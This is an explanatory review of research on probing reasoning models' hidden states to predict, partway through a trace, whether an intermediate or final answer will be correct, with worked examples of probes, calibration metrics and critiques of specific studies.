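# Predicting whether a reasoning model's answer will be right from its internal states before it finishes

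## What is predicted, from what, and how predictions are scored

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. On a hard mathematics problem, such a model typically tries an approach, states a candidate answer, writes something like "wait", rechecks a step, perhaps starts again, and eventually settles on a final answer. The working from one attempt is called a trace, and the trace up to some point is called a prefix.

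Since 2025, several research groups have tried to predict, while a model is still writing its reasoning trace, whether its answer will be right. They use the vectors the model computes along the way, the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and words of doubt in the text. If such predictions are reliable, an operator could stop a trace early when it has already reached a right answer or is heading for a wrong one. The predictions would also show how much information a model's internal states contain that its text leaves out. But "predicting whether the model will be right" covers several different tasks, so seemingly similar results often can't be compared.

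### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and each token has 33 hidden states, counting the vector that enters the first layer. A trace of 10,000 tokens therefore has 330,000 hidden states, and anyone predicting from them has to choose which layer and which tokens to read.

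Each layer contains attention heads and a feedforward network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes an attention head as a component that reads from the vectors at the current and earlier positions, weights them, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The feedforward network then transforms each position's vector separately. No head can read from a later position, so the hidden state at the end of a prefix can carry information about everything written so far, but about later text only to the extent that the prefix already makes that text likely.

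After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again. Usually it picks at random according to those probabilities, so the same prefix can lead to different endings. At "temperature zero" it always picks the most probable token, so the prefix determines the ending.

### The linear probe

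A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts some property from them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version for networks that classify images, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. For a yes-or-no property the linear probe is

p = σ(w·h + b)

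where h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a hidden state had only three entries, (1.0, −0.5, 2.0), with weights (0.8, 0.4, 0.3) and b = −0.2. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73. The probe would give this state a 73 percent chance of having the property.

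The experimenter collects many hidden states, labels each with y (1 if the property holds, 0 if not), and adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], a loss that is especially large for confident mistakes. The language model's own weights stay fixed. Many probes in this literature have one or more extra layers, but they are trained the same way.

Researchers then test the probe on examples they did not use to fit it. If a model has attempted the same problem ten times and some attempts go into the training set and others into the test set, a probe can do well just by recognising the problem. To avoid this, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, split the data by problem, so that no problem has traces in both sets.

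Even a good score on held-out data needs a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews ways a probe's accuracy can reflect the probe more than the model. One control is to shuffle the labels at random and refit the probe. Any accuracy it then reaches comes from memorising, which linear probes tend to do less than more flexible ones. Another comparison is with a classifier that sees only the text. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, compared their probe with BERT, an older language model that is good at classifying text. They reasoned that if BERT did equally well, there would be no need to suppose that the hidden states held extra information. Belinkov also gives a warning that is harder to address, which is that a probe can extract information the model never uses. A successful probe therefore shows that the hidden states correlate with the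 property, but not whether the property affects what the model goes on to write.

### Forced answering, rollouts and interventions

Forced answering means cutting a trace off at some point and prompting the same model to answer immediately. A rollout is a new continuation sampled from a given prefix. The share of rollouts that end in a right answer estimates the chance of success from that prefix, but this requires running the model many more times.

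The remaining two change the computation. Steering adds a vector, such as a direction found by a probe, to the hidden states during generation to see whether behaviour changes. Activation patching copies internal values from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the experimenter runs a model on "The Louvre is in", saves some of its activations (hidden states or the outputs of single components), and then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved values in place of its own. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied values carry information about the landmark that affects the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that such a result applies only to the difference between the two prompts. They also stress that the direction of copying matters, because restoring a behaviour shows that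 the copied values are sufficient for it in that setting, while breaking a behaviour shows that the overwritten values were needed.

### Four targets

The most obvious target is whether the final answer will be right. The experimenter lets the trace finish, grades the answer, and labels every prefix of the trace with that grade. Afzal and colleagues did this for two ordinary chat models prompted to reason step by step. They read the hidden states at 10% intervals through the trace and balanced their data so that half of the attempts were correct.

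A trace may also state several answers before it ends. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether each of these intermediate answers is right. A second language model picks out the answers and grades them to produce the labels. Each label applies to one stretch of the trace, so labels can differ from one stretch to the next.

Probes can also predict which answer the model will give. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for multiple-choice questions, using probes that pool information from many tokens to predict the letter, A to D, that the model will end up choosing. Such a probe could predict the model's choice perfectly without providing any information about whether that choice is correct.

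The last target is whether the model can still reach a right answer from the current prefix. Subhnil and colleagues define the continuation value of a prefix as the probability that a continuation sampled from it ends in a correct answer, and estimate it as the fraction of rollouts that do. They count a prefix as recoverable if this estimate exceeds 0.1 there or at a later point they checked in the same trace. Exceeding 0.1 requires at least one success in 8 rollouts, or two in 16.

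A short invented trace shows how the four differ. The problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. The right answer is 47. The model writes: "There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so 53. But the multiples of 15 are in both lists. There are 6 of them, which leaves 47. Wait, each list contains those 6, so they should come off both: 27 plus 14 comes to 41." It then answers 41. The rollout counts in the table are also invented.

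| Point in the trace | Is the final answer right? | Is the current answer right? | Which answer will the model give? | Rollouts that end right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "so 53" | No | No | 41 | 6 of 8 |
| After "leaves 47" | No | Yes | 41 | 7 of 8 |
| After "comes to 41" | No | No | 41 | 2 of 8 |

In the middle row, a probe output of 0.9 is a good prediction if the target is the current answer, a bad one if the target is the final answer, and almost exactly right when measured against the rollouts. Forcing the model to answer at this point would probably produce 47, its answer so far, rather than the answer it ends up giving. Forced answers therefore predict final answers well only when the model doesn't change its answer afterwards.

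When a model samples at random, the final-answer correctness of a trace is one draw from a distribution, and the continuation value is the mean of that distribution. Subhnil and colleagues point out that a probe trained on final-answer labels estimates the continuation value only if the hidden states it reads retain everything in the prefix that is relevant to the outcome. Random sampling also limits how accurately any probe can predict individual outcomes. If every prefix in a test set had a continuation value of 0.6, no probe could use the prefixes to distinguish traces that would end correctly from those that wouldn't. Afzal and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, where the prefix determines the ending, so this limit disappears, at least in principle.

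### AUROC, calibration error and Brier score

Suppose a probe scores five finished traces. Three were correct, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two were wrong, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three correct traces score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct trace scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

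AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five scores leaves it at 5/6, even though the probe's highest predicted chance of a correct answer falls to 45 percent. Halving does worsen calibration, which is how closely the scores match the share of traces that are correct. If a probe is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the traces it scores around 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed by sorting the predictions into bins, taking the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct traces, and averaging the gaps weighted by bin size. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, but two are enough for five traces. Below 0.5, the average score is 0.35 and half the traces are correct, a gap of 0.15. Above 0.5, the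 average is 0.8 and two thirds are correct, a gap of 0.133. The ECE is (2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.133)/5 = 0.14. For the halved scores, which all fall in the lower bin, it is 0.29.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between score and outcome, so lower is better. Here it is

(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.7² + 0.3²)/5 = 0.99/5 = 0.198

and a probe that always said 0.5 would get 0.25. The Brier score rewards both good ordering and good calibration, which makes it a sensible single number, but it also moves with the share of correct traces in the data. On a test set where 90 percent of traces are correct, a probe that says 0.9 every time gets 0.09. Its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated and no use for telling traces apart. Kadavath and colleagues ran into a real case. A classifier they had fitted on trivia questions got Brier scores of 0.194 on arithmetic and 0.200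 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, which looks like a tie. The AUROCs were 0.928 and 0.624. Their model failed most of the GSM8K problems, and low scores across the board were enough to keep the squared errors small.

Poor calibration is often easy to fix. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks were worse calibrated than older ones even though they made fewer classification errors. It recommended temperature scaling, which rescales the raw scores (w·h + b, for a linear probe) by a single number. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to fit that number on held-out data and notes that the rescaling doesn't change accuracy. It also doesn't change the order of a probe's scores, and therefore its AUROC, so a low AUROC is harder to fix.

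Accuracy is the share of traces that a probe classifies correctly. It depends on the cutoff above which a score counts as "correct", so a badly placed cutoff can make accuracy low even when the probe ranks traces fairly well. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested a probe on sentences that a language model had written itself. The AUROC was 0.76, but accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 was only 64 percent, because the probe scored most of the plausible sentences as true. A cutoff of about 0.88, chosen on a separate part of the data, raised accuracy to 71 percent.

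### From single statements to long traces

Both of these early studies worked with short texts. Kadavath and colleagues asked models to rate the probability that a proposed answer was true, and separately trained them to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The second method retrained the whole model rather than fitting a probe to frozen states. They worried that such a predictor might only measure how hard a question is for any model, but they found a small but noticeable model-specific component when they compared two models trained on different data. Azaria and Mitchell fitted a probe to a frozen model's hidden states, using true and false sentences on five topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested it on a sixth. Its average accuracy was 71 to 83 percent, depending on the model. Neither study used reasoning traces, though Kadavath and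 colleagues came close when they added part of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem. The predicted chance of success generally rose as they showed more of the solution, and it rose less for solutions that led to a wrong answer. Azaria and Mitchell foresaw that by the end of a longer text, the hidden states will reflect both correct and incorrect statements. This is normal in a reasoning trace, where the model writes the partial solution itself, may contradict it a paragraph later, and can pass through a right answer on the way to a wrong one. A prediction of correctness therefore has to specify which answer it concerns and at what point in the trace it was made.

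## Probes that judge intermediate answers

A reasoning model can reach a right answer early in its trace and then recheck it for hundreds or thousands of tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained a small probe for each combination of model and dataset to predict whether each intermediate answer is right. Later researchers have borrowed from their method and criticised it.

### From a trace to labelled answers

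Zhang and colleagues split a finished trace into paragraphs at blank lines and start a new chunk at each paragraph that contains "wait", "double-check", "alternatively", "make sure", "another way", "verify" or "to confirm". They give the chunks and the reference answer to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, which finds and grades the answers in the chunks. They merge any chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that has one.

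If the model in the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5 had started a new paragraph at "Wait", the method would produce two chunks, one ending at 47 and labeled "right", the other ending at 41 and labeled "wrong". The 53 would get no label because the model replaced it before the chunk ended.

For each chunk, the probe reads a single vector, the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token. On MATH, a set of competition problems, chunks from R1-Distill-Llama-8B average 615 tokens, so the probe uses only one of several hundred vectors from that layer. Each chunk is followed by either a paragraph containing a word like "wait" or the end of the trace. Since the model predicts its next token from this same vector, the probe could detect how likely the model is to continue checking, as well as anything the model has computed about the answer.

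### The weighted loss, and why many probes came out linear

The probe is a network with one small hidden layer:

p = σ(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂)

Here e is the hidden state, W₁ and b₁ turn it into d numbers, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and W₂ and b₂ combine the rest into one score. Strong models get most of their intermediate answers right, so a probe trained with the ordinary loss could do well by leaning towards "right" every time. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues minimize a weighted version:

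L = −(1/N) Σ [wα·yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

The label y is 1 for a right answer, w is the number of wrong chunks divided by the number of right ones in the training data, and α is a tuned hyperparameter. With α = 1, the right chunks have the same total weight as the wrong ones. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, 76.9 percent of the training chunks are right, so w is 0.30. The tuned α is 2, so each right chunk has 0.6 times the weight of a wrong one.

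The weighting also affects calibration. If chunks of a certain kind are right with probability q, the output that minimizes the weighted loss is wαq/(wαq + 1 − q) rather than q. With q = 0.8 and wα = 0.6, this is 0.71. A probe that fitted this loss perfectly would understate the chance of a right answer, so the loss alone gives no reason to expect good calibration.

Zhang and colleagues tried 216 settings for each probe, varying the learning rate, a penalty on large weights, and the parameters α and d. They set d to 0, 16 or 32, and a probe with d = 0 has no hidden layer, so it is linear. Fifteen of the 24 final probes are linear, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the hidden states encode correctness linearly.

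Their selection rule favours linear probes, though. They ranked the settings by validation accuracy and chose the one with the smallest d from the top ten, so a linear probe only had to reach the top ten to be chosen. But a third of all the settings were linear, so if the hidden layer made no difference, nearly every top ten would include a linear probe by chance. In nine of the 24 cases, the top ten had no linear probe. The hidden layer probably helps in those nine, while in the rest a weighted sum seems to capture the signal about as well as a small network.

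### How well the probes do

Zhang and colleagues used six open models. Five are "R1-Distill" models, which DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Alibaba's Qwen team trained the sixth, QwQ-32B, with reinforcement learning. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, AIME (a hard American school mathematics exam) and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. For AIME, they trained the probes on the exams from 1983 to 2024 and tested them on the 2025 exam. These are the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with each probe tested on new problems from the dataset it was trained on.

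| Dataset | Test problems | Test chunks | AUROC | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | ECE across all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,317 | 11,228 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01–0.05 |
| MATH | 491 | 3,380 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.03–0.13 |
| AIME | 30 | 323 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08–0.14 |
| KnowLogic | 320 | 2,596 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.10 |

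Probes tended to perform better on larger models, and the probe for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillation reached an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME. Probes also performed better on mathematics than on logic.

Zhang and colleagues' tables contain exceptions to their claim that every AUROC is above 0.7 and every ECE below 0.1. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has an AUROC of 0.67 on KnowLogic. Six of the 24 ECE values are 0.10 or higher, four of them on AIME, including the highest, 0.14 for the smallest Qwen model. Small test sets tend to inflate ECE, so some of these high values may be noise.

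The AIME accuracy of 0.85 looks like the best in the table only because most of the test chunks were incorrect. The same probe has a precision of 0.37 (the share of the chunks it labels as correct that are correct) and a recall of 0.38 (the share of correct chunks that it labels as correct). Together with the accuracy, these imply that only about 12 percent of the test chunks were correct. Labeling every chunk as incorrect would therefore be about 88 percent accurate, and predicting a probability of 0.12 for every chunk would get a Brier score of about 0.11, the same as the probe. The AUROC of 0.80 suggests that the probe does rank correct answers above incorrect ones, but the estimate is rough because it is based on about 40 correct chunks from at most 30 problems.

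The probe for QwQ-32B on GSM8K is well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.03. But at the usual cutoff it labels nearly every chunk as right, with a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.83.

Even so, the results on GSM8K and MATH come from thousands of chunks from problems outside the probes' training data, and an AUROC above 0.8 there is well above chance. Probes trained on one dataset have mixed results on others.

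### Predicting an answer before the model states it

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a probe could predict a chunk's answer before the chunk ended. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, they trained a probe on the hidden states at the end of each paragraph, labelling each paragraph by whether its chunk's eventual answer was correct. Accuracy peaked at 79 percent, and was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower halfway, and 5 points lower at 95 percent. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths. The ECE reached its minimum of 0.03 about 60 percent of the way through, while the Brier score kept improving to the end.

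They conclude that the hidden states contain information about an answer before the model has written it. The accuracy figures alone are weak support for this. Accuracy was about 65 percent a tenth of the way through, and always predicting "right" would probably have done at least as well, since roughly 77 percent of the training chunks were right. But the weighted loss gives less weight to right answers, which can lower accuracy at a fixed cutoff, and the AUROC also rose closer to the answer.

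The early signal may partly reflect an answer the model has already reached. A MATH trace from this model has six or seven chunks on average. If the model has just reached a right answer and is rechecking it, its next answer will probably be right too, and a hidden state near the start of the new chunk can carry information about the previous chunk. An easy problem would have a similar effect. Testing only the first chunk of each trace would show how much of the early signal concerns an answer the model has yet to work out.

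### Does training on long traces create the signal?

To find out where the signal comes from, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that shares its base model with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On MATH, this probe had much lower classification scores and higher calibration error than the reasoning model's probe. The researchers suggest that models acquire the signal, or at least strengthen it, when they train on long reasoning traces.

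But the comparison varies more than the models' training. The chat model writes one short solution, so Zhang and colleagues treated its whole output as a single chunk and read the hidden state at the last token. The 1,000 problems therefore gave at most 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 chunks for the reasoning model. The chat model's output also contains much less checking, so it has less text that could give the hidden state information about an error. Zhang and colleagues controlled for one difference by also scoring the reasoning model's probe on final answers only. This makes the prediction targets alike, but the length of the text and the amount of training data still differ.

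*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong signal in the same chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model solved GSM8K problems in numbered steps, and a linear classifier predicted whether its final answer would be right from the hidden state just before it announced that answer. The AUROC averaged 0.81 across layers. Zhang and colleagues got 0.82 on GSM8K for the reasoning model, though for intermediate answers. The set-ups differ, so I wouldn't read anything into the gap of 0.01, but the chat model's result makes it hard to believe that the signal exists only in models trained on long reasoning traces.

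Training may strengthen the link between hidden states and correctness. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) compares how much hidden states change from token to token in a reasoning model and a non-reasoning baseline. In the reasoning model, traces with correct answers show larger changes than traces with wrong ones, mostly near the end of the trace and in the higher layers. In the baseline, the difference is small everywhere. But each model wrote its own traces, so the contrast between models could come from the text as well as the training. Running both models over the same traces would separate the two effects.

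### The last layer, memorised problems and unfinished traces

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) raises several objections to the original experiments, including one to their use of the last layer. By that layer, the model has finished the computation that determines its next token, so a probe there gives little idea of where in the network the signal arises, and the layer is a poor place to intervene. This matters for explaining the signal and for testing whether changing it changes the reasoning, but it matters less for prediction. Sun and colleagues found that layer 29 of their model's 32 layers predicted correctness best.

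They also object that the models may have seen the test problems. MATH was public before any of these models existed, so a probe might detect that the model is reciting a remembered answer. That signal would still be useful on MATH but might vanish on new problems. Memorisation is less likely on two of the four test sets, because the 2025 AIME took place after DeepSeek had released the distilled models and KnowLogic appeared later still. The AIME result is good but is based on 30 problems, and the Llama probe does worst on KnowLogic. Memorisation could account for part of the gap between MATH and KnowLogic, but so could the models' heavier training on mathematics, and these results don't separate the two effects. Nwadike and colleagues avoided the problem by training a very small model from scratch on arithmetic puzzles, and linear probes could still predict correctness.

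The remaining objection is about traces that never finish. Zhang and colleagues saved about a quarter of the tokens by using the probe to stop reasoning early, but they capped traces at 10,000 tokens in that test. When Nwadike and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2025 AIME, 56.7 percent of its traces exceeded that limit. This figure overstates the problem for the original results, because the early-stopping test used the easier MATH problems and the data for the probes had a limit of 30,000 tokens.

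Even with the higher limit, Zhang and colleagues discarded every problem on which the model ran past it. This removed 5 of the 30 AIME test problems for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillation, and left the smallest Qwen model with only 762 of a possible 1,000 training problems on KnowLogic. A model that is still going after 30,000 tokens often fails to reach the right answer, and an operator would particularly want a warning in such cases, but the reported scores don't cover them.

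### Scoring the path instead of one point

A probe of this kind discards almost all of the computation that led to an answer. Since late 2025, several groups have tried to use more of it by measuring how the hidden state changes during a trace.

Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, do this without training a probe at all. They cut the trace into segments of 500 tokens and average the hidden states within each segment, which gives a sequence of vectors h₁, …, h_N at every layer. From these they compute three numbers and average each over the layers:

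- Net Change = ‖h_N − h₁‖ / N
- Cumulative Change = Σ ‖hₙ − hₙ₋₁‖, summed over n = 2, …, N
- Aligned Change = the average cosine of the angle between hₙ − hₙ₋₁ and h_N − h₁

Suppose the vectors had only two entries and the path went from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4). The straight line from start to end has length 5, so Net Change is 5/3, or about 1.67. Cumulative Change is 3 + 4 = 7. The two moves have cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 with the overall direction, so Aligned Change is 0.7.

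Vilas and colleagues tested three reasoning models on graduate-level science questions, the 2025 AIME and route-planning problems. When the answer was right, the model's hidden states tended to end further from where they started (Net Change, average AUROC 0.71), move less in total (Cumulative Change, 0.74 with the sign reversed) and move more directly towards their final position (Aligned Change, 0.73). Measures of how hidden states change from layer to layer had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.67, and measures based on the probabilities of the answer's first token had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.59. Vilas and colleagues did not compare their scores with a trained probe at a single position.

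Trace length may explain some of these results. Cumulative Change adds a term for every segment, so it grows as the trace gets longer. Net Change divides by the number of segments, so it shrinks unless the overall distance grows just as fast. If longer traces are more often wrong, both scores would predict correctness even if the shape of the path were unrelated to it. Vilas and colleagues argue that length alone is a poor guide, because choosing the shortest of five answers lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points compared with a majority vote. But that test compares answers to the same problem, while the AUROC also compares traces from different problems. Their scores on partial traces are more informative, because traces cut at the same point have the same length. AUROCs passed 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens, which is better than guessing but lower than the averages for whole traces.

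Sun and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between classifying answers from a single hidden state and also using how that state changes. They recorded the hidden state just before each numbered step and just before the final answer. Between the first two steps, the state moved almost the same distance in right and wrong attempts (170.1 and 169.8). Between the final step and the answer, it moved farther in right attempts (115.0 against 101.6). A linear classifier given both the last state and this last move reached an average AUROC of 0.83 across layers, with a peak of 0.87, compared with an average of 0.81 for the last state alone.

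Sun and colleagues argue that correctness shows in the path the model takes to its final state as well as in the final state itself, but the path added 0.02, so most of the signal was available in the final state. Their evidence that the path features measure more than length is stronger. The number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.65, against 0.85 for the path features at the best layer, and the path features did almost as well after Sun and colleagues balanced the data by length.

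Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) report a larger apparent gain in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*. They treat the hidden states at one layer as a curve, reduce each state to 15 numbers, and summarise the curve by its average position, its spread, its first and last points, its average velocity, and the mean and variability of its speed. A linear classifier on these features reached AUROCs of 0.88, 0.85 and 0.90 for three Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In a comparison with LLM-Check on the same responses from the largest model, the curve features scored 0.91 under a slightly different way of splitting the data. LLM-Check, an earlier method, computes separate scores from hidden states, attention and output probabilities, and the best of these reached 0.84.

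The choice of problems makes these numbers hard to interpret. Masoomi and colleagues used 86 problems from MATH, half from the easiest of its five levels and half from the hardest. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right on 85 percent of its attempts at the easy problems and 17 percent at the hard ones. Given those rates, a predictor that knew only whether a problem was easy or hard would have an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the path features. The same calculation gives 0.78 and 0.80 for the other two models, so the path features do add information there. Several of the features also describe positions rather than movement, and without a classifier trained on the last point alone, we can't tell how much the movement contributes.

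*Beyond Scalars* (2026) describes a score that borrows more heavily from physics. CoT-Kinetics treats reasoning as a particle moving through a force field and computes an "energy" from the first and second differences between hidden states, adjusted for the entropy of the output. These scores call for some caution because they differ on what a good path looks like. Vilas and colleagues found less total movement in right traces, while *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* reports larger token-to-token changes in them. Both findings can be true, because the first measure adds up movement between 500-token averages and the second compares changes at matching relative positions, so whether right traces move more depends on how movement is measured.

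### Pooling over tokens, and reading attention

A probe can also use more of the trace by reading many tokens and combining them. Boppana and colleagues needed this to predict which answer a model would give, because linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) applied a probe to each token of a trace in turn and found that its output changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so a single reading can be unreliable. Their alternative transforms each token's hidden state, keeps the largest value each entry has reached so far in the trace, and makes its prediction from those maxima.

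Their most detailed results concern whether a model will give a harmful response, rather than a wrong one. Across seven reasoning models and four kinds of training data, the probe with running maxima had an average AUROC of 0.925, against 0.720 for a probe on the last token. When the probes were trained on the models' own traces, as Zhang and colleagues' probes are, the last-token average was about 0.86 and the gap roughly halved. Taking maxima also suits harmfulness better than correctness, because one harmful passage can be enough to make a response harmful, whereas a right answer early in a trace doesn't prevent a wrong one later.

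Chrabąszcz and colleagues then trained a classifier on the path of the probe's outputs, using features such as trend, volatility and the position of the peak. This helped most where the pooled probe was weak, adding 21.7 AUROC points on average. Where the pooled probe already worked well, the classifier added little or nothing. On one set of harmful prompts, it raised the AUROC for Qwen3-14B from 0.73 to 0.81 but slightly lowered it for Qwen3-4B, from 0.88 to 0.86. They also applied the method to mathematics, where the average scores for right and wrong traces began to separate as the model moved from reading the problem to reasoning about it.

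Probes can also read attention weights, which show which earlier tokens the model draws on. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, with under 10 million parameters, to read every token of a reasoning step and predict whether the step is correct. One version reads hidden states from all layers. The other reads attention weights over the five preceding tokens, along with the model's scores for its most likely next tokens. The paper measures how well each version finds wrong steps by the area under the precision–recall curve, where guessing scores the share of steps that are wrong. For Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight datasets, guessing scored 0.28, the attention version 0.55 to 0.56, and the hidden-state version 0.58 to 0.60, depending on which model had labelled the training steps.

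Ni and colleagues' probe also did better than a linear probe that judges each token separately. It beat a version of their own transformer that judged tokens instead of steps, which suggests that part of the gain comes from judging a whole step at once. The hidden-state version kept working when Qwen3 models reasoned freely, without numbered steps. But Ni and colleagues never gave one probe both hidden states and attention, so their results don't show whether attention adds anything that the hidden states lack. Masoomi and colleagues also scored the two separately when they ran LLM-Check. On complete responses from their largest model, LLM-Check's hidden-state score reached 0.84 and its attention score 0.76.

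## Predicting the outcome from the first tokens, and the part played by difficulty

By the time a model states an intermediate answer, it has usually written hundreds of tokens of working, and a probe can draw on all of them. Several groups have instead probed the hidden states after the first step, after four tokens, or before the model has written anything. Their probes still predict final-answer correctness better than chance, sometimes much better. One possible explanation is that the probes mostly recognise hard problems, since there is hardly any reasoning to judge that early.

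### Before the model writes anything

A model processes the whole question before it generates its first token. Afzal and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the hidden state of the last prompt token whether the model's solution would be right. Their baseline, BERT, received only the text of the same prompt. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy on their balanced data.

| Model and problems | BERT, before any output | Probe, before any output | Probe, whole solution |
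|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, algebra (AQuA) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B, algebra (AQuA) | 60.1% | 64.7% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B, olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
| Mistral-7B, Chinese school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% | 71.4% |

The probe beat BERT in all six cases, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. Each test set had about 1,000 problems, so the smallest gaps could be noise, and the probe's scores are slightly inflated because they come from its best-performing layer. On the olympiad and school problems, BERT came close to the probe without using any hidden states, so the wording of the question contains much of the signal.

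For Llama on olympiad problems, reading the whole solution did not improve the prediction. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the early states may already encode the final answer, but their own test gives this little support. When they cut off 100 olympiad solutions at 30 percent of their length and told the model to answer at once, only 21 of the answers matched the one it gave when left to finish. Even at 99 percent of the length, only 57 matched, so the test is rough and the instruction itself seems to have disrupted the model's answers. Difficulty is a simpler explanation for the flat accuracy, because it stays the same throughout the solution.

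The biggest late improvement also has a mundane explanation. On AQuA, a multiple-choice dataset, the probe's score for Mistral rose from 67.4 percent nine tenths of the way through the solution to 80.2 percent at the end, and BERT also did better on the finished text. When Mistral's answer matched none of the options, the solution often ended with a complaint about the options, which both classifiers could detect.

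Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, also read the hidden state before any output, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the states separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, then scored new questions along the direction between the two averages. A direction learned from trivia questions predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and was more accurate than the models' stated confidence. The method worked less well on mathematics, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 for it on GSM8K.

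Lugoloobi and colleagues did better on mathematics by training linear probes directly on right and wrong labels. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at temperature zero, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.84 over GSM8K, MATH and the 2025 AIME. A baseline using TF-IDF, which weights the question's words by how distinctive they are, reached 0.64, and one using only the question's length reached 0.61. The hidden state therefore held a good deal of information that these simple summaries of the text did not capture.

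The hidden state seems to hold an estimate of difficulty, which can mean difficulty for people or difficulty for the model. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that linear probes could recover how hard people find problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. The rank correlation with the human ratings reached 0.88, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared human difficulty with the model's own success rate on the same AMC problems. Probes recovered the human ratings with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the models' success rates with only 0.40 to 0.64. The probe trained on the model's results still predicted that model's failures better than the human ratings did. The hidden state therefore reflects what is hard for the particular model as well as what is hard for people, which agrees with the small model-specific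 component that Kadavath and colleagues had found in their predictors.

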